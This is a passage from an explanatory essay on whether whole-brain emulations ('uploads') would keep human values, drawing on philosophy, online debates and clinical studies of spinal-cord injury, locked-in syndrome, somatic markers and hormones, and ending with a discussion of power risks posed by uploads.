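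If the minute is subjective, it lasts 0.06 seconds by the clock. Under the principle it is still a full minute of pain, while on the clock view it is only 0.06 seconds' worth. On the clock view, a doctor could therefore make a painful treatment a thousand times less bad by speeding up the patient, even though the patient would remember the same ordeal and complain of it just as bitterly. That is hard to accept, and at a factor of a million, a subjective year of agony would be no worse than half a minute of agony at normal speed.

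Counting subjective time also has an uncomfortable result. If a doctor could spare either one upload running at 1,000 times human speed or 900 ordinary people a minute of equally intense pain, the upload would come first, because it would experience 1,000 minutes of pain and the people would experience 900 in total. The upload's owner could double its claim to treatment by doubling its speed.

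## Which human concerns depend on having a body

A living person spends much of the day looking after a body: feeding it, washing it, resting it and earning the money that all this costs. Interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's inner state, never stops, and a drop in blood sugar or temperature can push every other thought aside. Some writers conclude that an upload, with none of this to attend to, would stop wanting what other people want. Their argument runs:

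1. Many human concerns depend on having a body that has needs and can die.
2. An upload has no such body.
3. So many of an upload's concerns would fade or change.
4. The change would set uploads against people who still have bodies.

Some concerns depend on the body only for their origin. People like sugar because their ancestors' bodies needed energy, and babies become attached to whoever feeds and holds them. But an upload starts as a copy of an adult brain, which evolution and childhood have already shaped. Similarly, a man who fears dogs because one bit him when he was four still fears them after that dog is dead. A concern therefore depends on having a body, in the sense that matters for uploads, only if the body is still sustaining it.

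Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, mention that software might one day grow an emulated brain from a single simulated cell. If that brain developed without even a virtual body, the resulting mind might never acquire these concerns.

### Missing signals and missing needs

The simplest kind of upload without a body is an emulated brain with nothing attached. It would receive no signals from a stomach and no hormones from fat or the gut. It could still feel hungry, because an emulation needs a value for every variable, and setting a missing hormone to zero can cause hunger. Fat cells release leptin, a hormone that indicates how much energy the body has stored, and people born unable to make it are hungry nearly all the time. An upload with its leptin set to zero might feel that it was starving and have no way to eat. Engineers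 would more likely hold such variables at comfortable levels, so that the upload never felt hungry.

An upload could have a virtual body that sends all the normal signals but has no real needs. Its stomach would rumble at noon, but it could skip lunch for a year without harm. If the upload's concerns changed, it would be because it knew its body had no needs.

It is unclear how much knowing that they could not starve or freeze would affect uploaded people. People eat lunch because they are hungry, rarely because they have worked out that they would otherwise starve. Fear is also hard to reason away. Linssen and Lemmens describe experiments in which people steered a robot while seeing through its camera. When something threatened the robot, for instance when an experimenter held it over a cliff, the operators' skin and brains reacted as if their own bodies were in danger. Knowledge has more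 effect on long-term plans. Somebody who knew they could never starve or freeze would have little reason to save for old age.

### Does caring require being alive?

Enactivists, a school of thinkers in philosophy and biology, hold a more radical view, treating mind as part of what living things do to keep themselves going. A standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food for the bacterium only because the bacterium is a chemical process that falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself. Enactivists think this need to keep rebuilding is how anything first comes to be good or bad for anyone.

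The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that an organism's existence matters to it because it must keep acting in order to exist, whereas a stone exists without doing anything. Ezequiel Di Paolo later added that survival alone is not enough for this, and that the organism must also register whether things are getting better or worse for it and adjust before it is too late. A computer running an upload seems to do neither, since technicians replace its parts and pay for its electricity. If so, the upload might have a copy of every desire the original had without anything mattering to it.

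One can object that an upload might have to act to stay in existence. If it paid for its own hosting, reported cooling failures and moved to a better host when the old one went bankrupt, it would be keeping itself going with the help of technicians, much as people do with the help of farmers and plumbers. An enactivist can answer that a bacterium makes its own parts, while the upload only pays for them. That is a real difference, but Jonas's reasoning was about having to act to stay in existence, and it isn't obvious why making one's own parts should be decisive.

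Even if enactivists are right, their view gives little reason to fear that uploads would turn against people, because an accurate upload would treat others as the original did, whether or not anything mattered to it. If the upload of a devoted mother started to neglect her children, the emulation would be missing some bodily process that affected her behaviour, and modellers could look for it and try to add it. Some enactivists would say that no program could capture the way an organism maintains itself. If so, accurate uploads are impossible and the question of what they would want doesn't arise.

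The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller also finds goals in living tissue, though he doesn't say that only living things can have them. He argued in 2022 that a body has "values" in the sense that a thermostat has a goal, because the body acts to keep temperature, blood sugar and much else within certain ranges. He calculates that if organs voted in proportion to their weight or number of cells, the brain would get between 0.5 and 2 percent of the vote. The brain's values can conflict with the body's, as when a girl with anorexia says she shouldn't eat today while her failing heart rhythm indicates that she must. Miller's subject is what AI systems should protect, and he complains that people who look forward to whole-brain emulation never ask for whole-body emulation.

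Most of these bodily goals don't matter for predicting what an upload would do. The immune system, for example, destroys abnormal cells every day, mostly without the brain detecting it. An upload without an immune system lacks a protection the original had, but it hasn't lost a desire, because the brain never had a desire to destroy those cells. Losing a bodily goal can change behaviour only if the body used to signal that goal to the brain, as it does through hunger, pain or nausea.

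Miller adds that if people moved to servers in orbit, the servers would be their new bodies, with needs that might be quite different from what the minds wanted. The minds wouldn't feel those needs by default, because nothing in the human brain evolved to detect a problem like a failing power supply. An upload would learn of one from a report, as people learn that they have high cholesterol. An engineer could, however, connect the server's temperature to the sensation of fever.

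### A quarrel about love

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in the comments on his post *Four visions of transformative AI success* with a reader called Lichdar, who had said that love, caring and family belong to the biological body. Lichdar thought that people who altered themselves but stayed mostly biological would probably still value these things, while digital minds would not, because very different pressures would shape them.

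Byrnes pointed out that people who have been quadriplegic all their lives can love. He suggested that if engineers replaced such a person's brain with a perfect emulation, and gave it similar inputs and outputs in digital form, it would still love. He agreed that people could build digital minds with nothing like human values, but he didn't think a perfect emulation would be one of them.

Lichdar replied that a quadriplegic is a living being who needs comfort and could easily die, and who therefore has good reason to express love, since it moves other people to provide care. A digital copy of the same brain would immediately have other priorities, such as switching to a different body. Lichdar also argued that a perfect emulation of Byrnes would not keep Byrnes's values. If the same brain were on a steady drip of cocaine, its values would probably shift, although only the inputs had changed.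 The same person would also have different values living among cannibals than living among Shakers, a celibate Christian sect.

Byrnes was baffled by this argument. He said that cocaine changes how the brain works, so its effects are evidence that the mind does come from the brain. An engine would also produce a different torque in the ocean, he said, but the torque would still come from the engine. Lichdar accepted the comparison and replied that uploading is like throwing the engine into the ocean and expecting the usual torque. Byrnes had already said that he didn't plan to continue, and the exchange ended there.

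Byrnes and Lichdar agreed on more than either acknowledged. Byrnes had assumed that the upload would get similar inputs, and Lichdar had conceded that a digital copy could "perhaps" have human values if its makers replicated all the biological conditions. Lichdar was thinking of an upload with different inputs, and Byrnes never denied that different inputs can change a mind. The remaining question is which inputs uploads will actually get, and their builders will decide that.

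We can't learn much about losing one's needs from either example. A quadriplegic person still gets hungry, because hormones reach the brain through the blood, and is as mortal as anyone else. The example shows that love doesn't require control of one's limbs. Cocaine acts directly on the brain's chemistry, which is a far more drastic change than being permanently safe and well fed.

Lichdar's point about the usefulness of love is weak. Evolution may well have favoured love because it kept helpless people alive, but people love even when it isn't useful to them, as when they love parents who no longer recognise them or children who have died. An upload that needed no care would have one less reason to show affection but would still feel it.

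In other comments, Lichdar gives a reason based more on death than on signals from the body. Lichdar wants to die so that biological children can take over, and thinks that many human values come from reproduction and would weaken if nobody needed replacing. This is plausible for someone who values children as successors, but less so for parents who love a particular child and have never thought of her as a replacement. Still, people who didn't die would probably have fewer children, if only because the world would fill up, so fewer of them would ever experience loving one.

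### Putting the needs back

In a 2013 online discussion, one participant expected to want roughly the same things after uploading as before, and saw no reason why an altruist should stop being one. A sceptic replied that this depended on what the emulation included. In the most common case, the sceptic argued, an upload would have no body and so no hunger, thirst or tiredness, which would make it a new type of agent. The sceptic thought that physiological needs are most of what defines people, and that someone free of human weaknesses might lose all allegiance to humanity.

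Others doubted that such needs define anyone in a rich country. One said that a middle-class student hardly thinks about food and shelter as long-term goals, yet we still count the student as human. The sceptic replied that people spend only a few hours a day thinking, and the rest sleeping, eating, having sex, exercising or earning money to support a family. The other side answered that most of this earning is already remote from the need behind it. If working adults had to pay for cloud computing instead of rent, their thoughts and plans might stay much the same.

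Another participant then asked why uploads had to lack these feelings. If we thought it important, the participant argued, we could build uploads to have whatever makes people human, whether that is hunger, boredom or a thousand things together. The sceptic first argued from definitions, saying that software isn't a human being, just as a simulated piece of wood isn't wood. When asked again whether an exact simulation with all the typical human limitations would want what humans want, the sceptic said "probably yes".

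That is a large concession, because it reduces the argument's second premise to a claim about how people will choose to build uploads. The sceptic also asked whether, if we copied everybody into a computer and then killed all the people, it would help that software somewhere still wanted the same things. The sceptic felt that humanity would have perished, while the other participant thought that some things would be lost and others would survive, as happens to a person between the ages of 18 and 80. One can agree with the sceptic here and still expect uploads to have human desires, because the plan is objectionable for killing people, however faithful the copies are.

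Many supporters of uploading expect uploads to have bodies. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects this because so much of our thinking is about physical needs and desires. Linssen and Lemmens argue that some kind of body is unavoidable, because the brain areas used for sensing and moving the body are too entangled with those used for planning and judgment to separate cleanly. An upload's body, whether virtual or robotic, would no longer house the brain, so the upload could survive the body's destruction.

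In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, the historian Michael Bess says that a machine mind would need much more than a body that feels hungry to be recognisably human. It would also need hormones, pain, disease, inattention and lapses of memory, along with parents, friends, enemies, jealousy and unfair treatment. He questions the point of creating a machine mind with all of these. He grants that the new body might last longer, and that someone about to be hit by a bus could send their mind to a spare body at home. He thinks people who want much greater powers than that would have to give up their humanity to get them.

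Many cases fall between the two. An upload could get hungry and tired without ever facing famine or cancer. Many people in rich countries already live close to this, and Bess wouldn't call them less human for it.

The harder problem is who controls the settings for needs such as hunger. If an upload can turn its hunger off, eating is closer to a choice than to a need. If it can't, someone else can, and that person has a power over the upload that no government has ever had over a citizen. Making the need real also means letting the upload starve when it fails to eat, even though keeping it alive would take no extra resources. Most humans would consider it monstrous for a designer to do that, even to preserve human values.

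### One baker, three designs

Greta is a baker of 52, well known in her town, with an eleven-year-old son called Paul. She is dying, and a company offers to upload her. Suppose that the upload works, has a mind and learns normally. The company sells three designs:

- Brain only: Greta gets a camera, a microphone and a speaker, and software holds the signals from her missing body at comfortable levels.
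- Real needs: Greta gets a virtual body that becomes hungry, tired and ill. Food takes work to get. If the body dies, the company deletes her, and it keeps no backups.
- Optional needs: Greta gets a virtual body, but she can switch off hunger, tiredness and pain, and the company saves a backup every night.

Nobody has run such an upload, so the table gives only guesses about what Greta would care about after some years.

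| Concern | Brain only | Real needs | Optional needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Fades to a memory | Stays | Becomes a pleasure she chooses |
| Fear of death | Moves to the server and its owner | Stays, and extends to the server | Centres on the backups |
| Love of Paul | Stays, without touch | Stays | Stays, but she may misjudge what he needs |
| Craft | Turns into teaching, or into something new | Stays useful | Becomes an art |
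| Reputation | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Hunger depends on the body more than anything else in the table, but even hunger might take time to fade. If brain-only Greta sees a loaf through her camera, she may want it, because her brain has linked the sight of bread with eating it for fifty years. She can no longer eat it, so the link should weaken, as learned responses usually do when the reward stops. An upload with frozen synapses couldn't unlearn the link and might go on wanting bread for as long as it ran.

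Fear of death would probably survive uploading in some form, with or without a body. A racing heart is part of what fear feels like, so uploaded people without bodies might feel it less sharply, but they would still have plenty to fear. Linssen and Lemmens quote a warning that anybody with access to the computer could erase or change an upload. They also point out that backups make death a matter of degree. Someone restored from the previous night's backup would lose only a day. But uploaded people who died for good might lose much longer lives. Linssen and Lemmens cite the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who wrote that a stupid accident would be ten times more absurd if it took 900 years from a man instead of 90.

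They also describe an experiment in which researchers told participants that a university would store a digital likeness of them for future generations. When the researchers admitted that this was false, the participants became so angry that the researchers abandoned the study. If people can care that much about a likeness that can't think, Greta would surely care about her backups.

Greta's love for Paul doesn't depend on her own bodily needs, so there is no obvious reason for it to fade when they do. But she could come to understand his needs less well. People who have just eaten tend to underestimate how hungry they will be later, and rested people underestimate other people's exhaustion. Psychologists call this an empathy gap. If Greta switched off tiredness for three years, she might love Paul as much as ever but be puzzled that he can't do his homework at ten at night. If she still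 got tired herself, she would understand why without being told.

Baking is partly a response to constraints. Dough spoils, the ovens have to be hot before dawn, and customers need breakfast. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes it as a major worry that technology can damage things we hold dear by removing constraints they rely on. If hunger is optional and software can copy a perfect loaf, nobody needs a baker. Greta might bake anyway. People still ride horses and knit jumpers, and some of them care about it more than anyone did when it was necessary. But many grandchildren of weavers don't weave, and Greta too might stop baking after a few years.

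Reputation depends on other people more than on the body. Greta would still want respect in every version, but her old customers can't eat virtual bread, so she might start to care more about what other uploads think of her. Linssen and Lemmens suggest that someone with a guaranteed existence might no longer feel the need to leave a legacy.

The optimist of 2013 would probably recognise Greta in all three versions, at least at first. Another participant in that discussion accepted that an altruist would still be altruistic in the first minute after uploading, but worried about the 999,999th. An upload would reach that minute after almost two years of subjective time, which would take less than 17 hours of real time at a speed factor of 1,000. Uploads could also change for reasons unrelated to losing a body, and over years those changes might matter more.

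### Conflict without ill will

The last premise is that changed concerns would set uploads against embodied people. This could happen without uploads becoming cruel. Suppose that ten thousand of them live in a data centre at the edge of Greta's town, and the company tests its diesel generators every week. The uploads rely on the generators to stay alive, but the generators produce soot, and some of the neighbours' children have asthma. An upload who remembers having lungs can fully understand the neighbours' complaint and still want the generators.

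Land could be a bigger problem. With the energy use that Schöfmann and colleagues measured on present chips, an upload at human speed would need about 2.2 megawatts. A solar farm yields very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night:

2,200,000 watts ÷ 10 watts per square metre = 220,000 square metres, or 22 hectares

The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, counting pasture, so one upload would need as much land as it takes to feed 37 people. A million uploads would need an area about the size of Great Britain. If computers became as efficient as the brain, each upload would need only two square metres, and there would be little reason to compete for land. How much uploads and farmers compete for land therefore depends far more on how efficient computers become than on whether uploads still get hungry.

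Medicine would also divide people. Uploads wouldn't get cancer, so if they paid taxes and voted, they might prefer to spend the research budget on more reliable computers. Greta would vote for the children's hospital because of Paul, but her vote might be less certain once he had grown old and died, or become an upload himself. Such neglect seems a more realistic danger than hatred, and it could do as much harm if uploads held most of the votes or money.

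However, different needs can also make it easier to live together. Uploads wouldn't compete with embodied people for food, donor kidneys or places in a nursing home. People with different needs already share countries, mostly without violence, and childless taxpayers pay for schools. They manage this because they have courts and elections, and because neither side can ignore the other. Different needs would lead to serious conflict only if both sides needed something scarce, and uploads either cared too little about embodied people to compromise or were powerful enough not to have to.

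The virtual body is also a doubtful remedy for this problem. The people who fought history's wars, many of them over land, needed food, could die and often had children to feed. An upload that would die in a power cut has more reason to seize a power station than one that could pause until the power returned.

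## What people with altered bodies tell us

The best available evidence about what an upload would want comes from living people whose bodies have changed. Some have lost most of the feeling in their bodies or the power to move, and others take drugs that change their appetites. No such condition cuts the brain off from the body completely. Each blocks some signals and leaves others:

| Condition | Mostly lost | What still reaches the brain |
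|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal-cord injury at the neck | Feeling and movement below the injury | Signals from the head, hormones, and signals from the organs through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord |
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic responses such as a racing heart | Touch, pain, hormones |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement | Much bodily sensation, including pain |

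### Emotion after spinal-cord injury

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body. If he was right, people whose spinal cord injuries keep their brains from sensing a tight stomach or shaking legs should feel less fear.

For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), Hohmann interviewed 25 American veterans with spinal cord injuries, five at each of five levels of the spine. Hohmann, who was also paraplegic and knew all the men, asked them to compare emotional events from before and after the injury. Twenty-four reported less sexual excitement, 20 less anger and 18 less fear, and the decline tended to be greater the higher the injury. One man with an injury high in the neck had dropped a cigarette in bed where he couldn't reach it. He eventually put it out, but said he had not felt afraid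 at all. Another still shouted when he saw an injustice, because people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he called what he felt "a mental kind of anger".

However, 23 of the men had become more sentimental. They choked up more easily at farewells, in church or at the cinema. A general dulling of emotion can't explain this. Hohmann suggested that they might be mildly depressed, or that adjusting to the injury had made them more aware of tender feelings.

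Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings*, repeated the research with 37 patients in the Netherlands. They scored bodily feelings, such as shaky hands, separately from mental ones, such as a sense of having no control. Twenty-three patients could remember comparable frights from before and after the injury. Their average score for mental fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the score for bodily fear stayed at 7.6. Anger didn't change significantly. When all the patients rated how their emotions had changed, their average ratings leaned towards stronger emotion on 18 of 20 scales.

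Patients with higher injuries lost more of the bodily side of fear, but their mental fear didn't decrease along with it. Others may have made up for lost sensations with new ones. Some felt emotions in parts of the body that had no working connection to the brain, much as amputees feel a missing limb.

Bermond and colleagues think Hohmann's method produced the decline. He asked the men to recall a particularly notable event from before the injury, but the later event only had to be comparable. Anyone who starts with such a notable event will probably report a decline. Hohmann also expected to find dulled emotions, and his subjects may have sensed this. When Bermond's team told their own patients afterwards that, according to most theories, the body plays a large role in emotion, about a fifth changed their minds about how emotional they were.

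That is a problem for Hohmann, but it also shows how little we can rely on any of these self-reports, including those Bermond's team collected. Some of Hohmann's subjects admitted giving false answers to an able-bodied researcher because they didn't want him to think them odd, and all of Bermond's interviewers were able-bodied.

Most later evidence favours Bermond. *Examining the effect of spinal cord injury on emotional awareness* (Deady, North and colleagues, 2010) notes that the belief that these injuries dull emotion has persisted despite many studies that found no such effect. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an exception, an experiment in which people with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes. *Chronic Pain Modulates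 Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites another, a 2019 finding that people with these injuries rely more on reasoning, and less on sharing the feeling, when they interpret other people's emotions. If Greta the baker did the same after being uploaded, she might have to work out that her son was frightened instead of feeling it with him.

Hohmann's quotations from patients fit Bermond's results better than Hohmann's own conclusion does. The man who felt a mental kind of anger had lost the heat and the shaking, but he still objected to injustice. An upload with no body would lose more than these patients did.

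### Gut feelings and gambling

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues that bodily signals also guide decisions. According to his somatic-marker hypothesis, considering an option partly recreates the bodily state that accompanied similar choices in the past. This "marker" makes the option feel promising or dangerous and narrows the range of options before careful reasoning begins. If a living body has to supply the markers, the upload of a prudent person might become reckless.

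Damasio developed the idea from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes one patient, known as Elliot, who lost this tissue because of a tumour. He did as well as other people on tests of reasoning, and often better, but he could no longer plan ahead and kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners. He also had trouble feeling and expressing emotion.

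Damasio's laboratory tested such patients with the Iowa Gambling Task. A player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Over ten cards, the average results are:

A or B: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

C or D: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Players don't know these figures. In the first experiment, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the safer decks, while six patients with frontal damage kept preferring the risky ones. A second experiment measured sweating through the skin's electrical conductance. Healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from a risky deck, but the patients did not. In a third, healthy players started to sweat and to avoid the risky decks before they could explain what was wrong with them. Half the patients worked out which decks were bad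 but still played badly.

Critics reply that players may understand the game earlier than Damasio's team thought. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes an experiment in which Fernie and Tunney asked players every ten cards what they knew. Most showed partial knowledge from about the 20th card. They played well, but their sweating didn't differ between good and bad decks at any stage. A new experiment in the same article, with payoffs that changed during the game, also failed to support the hypothesis.

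Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues combined 15 studies in *Sweating the small stuff* (2019) and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and success at the task. This accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences in players' success. It also doesn't show that sweating helps anyone choose, since players may sweat because they already suspect a deck.

Removing the bodily signals is a better test. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the task to 20 people with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck and 20 matched controls, and found no significant difference in their choices or winnings. They point out that the signals might still reach the brain through the vagus nerve or the blood. But they also cite an earlier report that people with damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord chose too many risky cards.

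Pure autonomic failure is harder for Damasio to explain. In this disease, the nerves that control the heart, sweat glands and other organs fail in middle age, so a fright produces little bodily reaction for the brain to sense. Hugo Critchley and colleagues scanned patients' brains for *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001). Compared with healthy people, patients showed different activity in part of the brainstem whatever the task, and in two regions of the cortex depending on the situation. The missing responses therefore affect the brain. But *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that patients did as well as healthy people on the gambling task, at recognising emotional faces and at understanding other people's thoughts. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, a result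 that still needs confirmation.

Damasio can answer this objection because his hypothesis includes an "as-if" loop, in which the brain predicts the body's reaction and uses the prediction instead. Patients who lose their bodily responses late in life could rely on decades of such predictions. Supporters also point to evidence from brain scans and drugs. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* argues that critics wrongly assume markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. But a 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses "rather overwhelming".

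The as-if loop makes the hypothesis harder to refute, but it also means that an upload could probably make sensible choices at first even if Damasio is right. An accurate emulation would include the part of the frontal cortex that Elliot lost, along with the predictions the original's brain had learned. Those predictions might become less useful after years with no body to correct them.

### Locked in

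Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem. The patient is fully conscious but can't speak or move, except perhaps to blink or look up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Patients rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst period they had known, to +5, as good as the best period before the stroke.

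Of the 65 patients whose answers the researchers could use, 47 rated themselves happy, with a median of +3, and 18 unhappy, with a median of −4. Only 7 percent of those who answered the question wished for euthanasia. But 58 percent didn't want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped. Even among the happy patients only half wanted resuscitation, so being happy evidently doesn't always bring a strong wish to go on living.

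The survey probably makes life with the syndrome look better than it is. Almost half of those invited never replied, and they may have been the most miserable. Those who replied but skipped the questions on wellbeing were in more pain than those who answered them. Patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, which made it hard to complain about the helper. And many had partly recovered, since 55 percent could produce some speech and 70 percent could move a limb a little.

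People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. This may be because patients adapt, or because unhappy ones die sooner. To help separate these explanations, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed 39 patients over time in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. According to a summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 percent reported a stable or better quality of life after six years, and the degree of physical handicap at the start didn't predict the later ratings. This makes adaptation more plausible, though a follow-up can include only survivors. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* and noted that patients often rate their lives better than relatives and carers expect.

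For uploads, this is evidence that a person can live for years with almost no control over a body and still find life worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence about losing the body's needs, because locked-in patients still have those needs and depend on other people to meet them. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of the 25 didn't tell clinical staff about it.

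### Hormones and appetite

Hormones can change desires without any injury, but it is easy to mistake the effects of circumstances for those of the body. In a 1975 experiment, men with spinal injuries in the neck described less arousal at pictures of women than men with injuries lower down the spine did. Bermond and colleagues object that the men with neck injuries were all in hospital and had been injured for about nine years on average, compared with three for the others. Long sexual inactivity can lower sex hormones, and therefore desire, regardless of the state of the spinal cord.

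Medical treatment shows the effect of hormones more directly. Men whose doctors suppress their testosterone to treat prostate cancer usually lose much of their interest in sex. Semaglutide, a drug that imitates a gut hormone, makes people less hungry, and many say they no longer think about food all day. Appetite generally returns when they stop taking it. In a trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder took low weekly doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on the drug craved alcohol less and drank less on the days they drank, though they didn't drink on fewer days.

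These treatments are closer than any injury to what an engineer would do to an upload. A brain-only upload with its hormones held at comfortable levels would be a little like a patient on a permanent dose. The drugs show that such settings can change a person's cravings within weeks. But trials of these drugs measure eating, drinking and weight, and seldom test whether patients still care about the same people and causes. Everyday experience suggests that they do, since a father who has lost his appetite still cooks for his children.

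### Cortex cut off from its inputs

To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect one hemisphere's cortex from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. The disconnected cortex receives no nerve signals from the body or the outside world, except signals for smell in some cases.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined scalp recordings from ten children who were awake, made before surgery and between six months and three years after it. In seven children the surgeons had isolated a whole hemisphere, and in three a large part of one. The main measure was how steeply electrical power *P* falls as frequency *f* rises:

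*P*(*f*) ∝ *f*<sup>*β*</sup>

The exponent *β* is negative, and it becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. After surgery, it fell in the isolated cortex of all ten children to values typical of deep sleep in a comparison group of 44 healthy children. Large waves slower than two per second also appeared in the isolated cortex, while activity in the opposite hemisphere still resembled wakefulness.

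Surgery had disconnected the two hemispheres from each other, but only the one that had also lost its connections to deeper structures slowed down. Colombo and colleagues therefore think that signals from structures such as the brainstem and thalamus do more to keep the cortex in its waking state than signals from other parts of the cortex.

They conclude cautiously that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. Slow waves don't prove this, since people sometimes dream in deep sleep, and the tissue was diseased before the surgery. Earlier brain scans had found that an isolated hemisphere keeps much of its normal pattern of coordinated activity, so some researchers suggested that it might be an "island of awareness".

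The recordings are a reason not to emulate only the cortex. They are weaker evidence about an upload without a body, because a whole-brain emulation would include the brainstem and thalamus. People with locked-in syndrome or a broken neck are awake, so the brain can evidently stay awake without many of the signals it normally exchanges with the body, but nobody knows whether it would stay awake without any of them.

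Sensory deprivation does nearly the opposite. It leaves the brain intact but takes away most of what there is to perceive. In the 1950s the psychologist Donald Hebb paid students to lie down around the clock wearing goggles, gloves and other gear that blocked most sensation. According to an article in The Conversation, most gave up after two or three days because they could no longer think coherently and had begun to hallucinate. The article concludes that an upload would need an artificial body to stay sane.

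That goes further than the experiment supports. The students still had heartbeats, meals and full bladders, so signals from inside the body were not enough to keep them well. They lacked things to look at, listen to and do. A camera, a microphone and good company might meet most of that need without a body.

### Moods, drives and commitments

The evidence suggests that bodily signals readily change moods and drives, such as hunger, lust and the intensity of anger, while long-held commitments usually outlast the loss of those signals. Several of Hohmann's subjects felt far less sexual drive but still wanted closeness. For one, sex now mattered only with a woman he cared about. Another, who had been unfaithful to two previous wives, no longer had any wish to be. In Bruno's survey, 82 percent were comfortable with their personal relationships, although only 21 percent spent most of the day on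 activities they considered important.

None of these researchers set out to measure commitments, so part of the case rests on what they didn't report. If spinal injuries regularly made parents indifferent to their children, doctors would surely have noticed. A slow change in priorities would be easier to miss. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients may be those who managed to reorder their needs and values, while the unhappy ones couldn't let go of their old lives. If so, being locked in changed what some people cared about. The change probably came from adapting to a new life rather than from a missing signal, but an upload would have to adapt to a new life too.

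Elliot's case shows another way for commitments to fail. He could still reason about what a sensible person would do, but he couldn't reliably act that way. An emulation with errors in its emotional circuits might keep the original's principles but be unable to act on them. Such an error could be hard to detect, since Elliot passed almost every reasoning test that Damasio's laboratory gave him.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the adults had years of ordinary bodily life before anything changed, and they still have living, mortal bodies. Their earlier years matter less than they seem to, because an adult's upload would start with the same kind of history. Their living bodies are a more serious problem, because these patients can all starve, catch pneumonia and die, and they know it. If that knowledge, or some bodily signal they all still receive, keeps people's commitments in place,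 no study of patients could reveal it.

These people have also lived with their conditions for decades at most. The longest case in Bruno's survey had lasted 28 years. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 28 years in about ten days.

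## Other ways an uploaded person's aims could change

A virtual body that got hungry and tired like the original would remove only one reason for an uploaded person's aims to drift from other people's. Power, errors in the copy, self-editing, long separation and competition between copies could all still cause trouble. Power might cause trouble without changing what the upload wants, and competition could change what most uploads want even if no individual upload's aims changed.

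### A faithful copy with unusual power

In *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, Roger Dearnaley warns against assuming that human desires would make uploads aligned, and gives Stalin as a counterexample. People need locks and police because they aren't aligned with one another. Dearnaley thinks even very good parents fall short of true alignment, which would mean having no selfish desires and wanting to survive only in order to keep helping.

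Most people behave tolerably, partly because others are similarly capable and can stop them. An upload might escape that check by running fast, copying itself or improving its own mind. Other uploads would be in danger too. Dearnaley imagines somebody who has raised their IQ to 1,000 and then faces a rival with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. He adds that torture and mind control would work far better in a virtual world than in the physical one.

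Dearnaley doubts that ambitious uploads would settle for virtual palaces, even though these would cost little and harm nobody. Dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, as well as real houses for relatives who still have bodies. They almost never retire, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

Dictators are weak evidence of what great power would do to an ordinary person who was uploaded. Dearnaley admits that they may be a biased sample, and people who fight their way to absolute power are probably more ruthless than most to begin with. An early upload would also have much less power than a dictator. It would need about 20,000 chips to run at up to five times human speed, and the owner of the chips could switch it off, so the owner would be the greater worry. Dearnaley's argument applies better to later uploads, if they become cheap, fast and easy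 to improve.

Dearnaley would give each original person one vote, shared by the upload and all its copies, because otherwise anyone with enough computers could win an election by copying themselves. Hanson also thinks one vote per upload would work badly, but he suggests weighting votes by how fast each upload runs, which would require intrusive monitoring. A reader of Dearnaley's essay objected that many societies have denied most people any say. Dearnaley replied that even a few disaffected people with the skill to do massive damage are too dangerous for a high-tech society. The reader wondered whether this applied to uploads, since somebody could shut down the troublemakers.

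Dearnaley would also ban most of the advantages of being digital or allow them only on conditions such as giving up mental privacy. He wants a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload to enforce these rules, which requires that someone has already built such an AI.

### A copy that is slightly wrong

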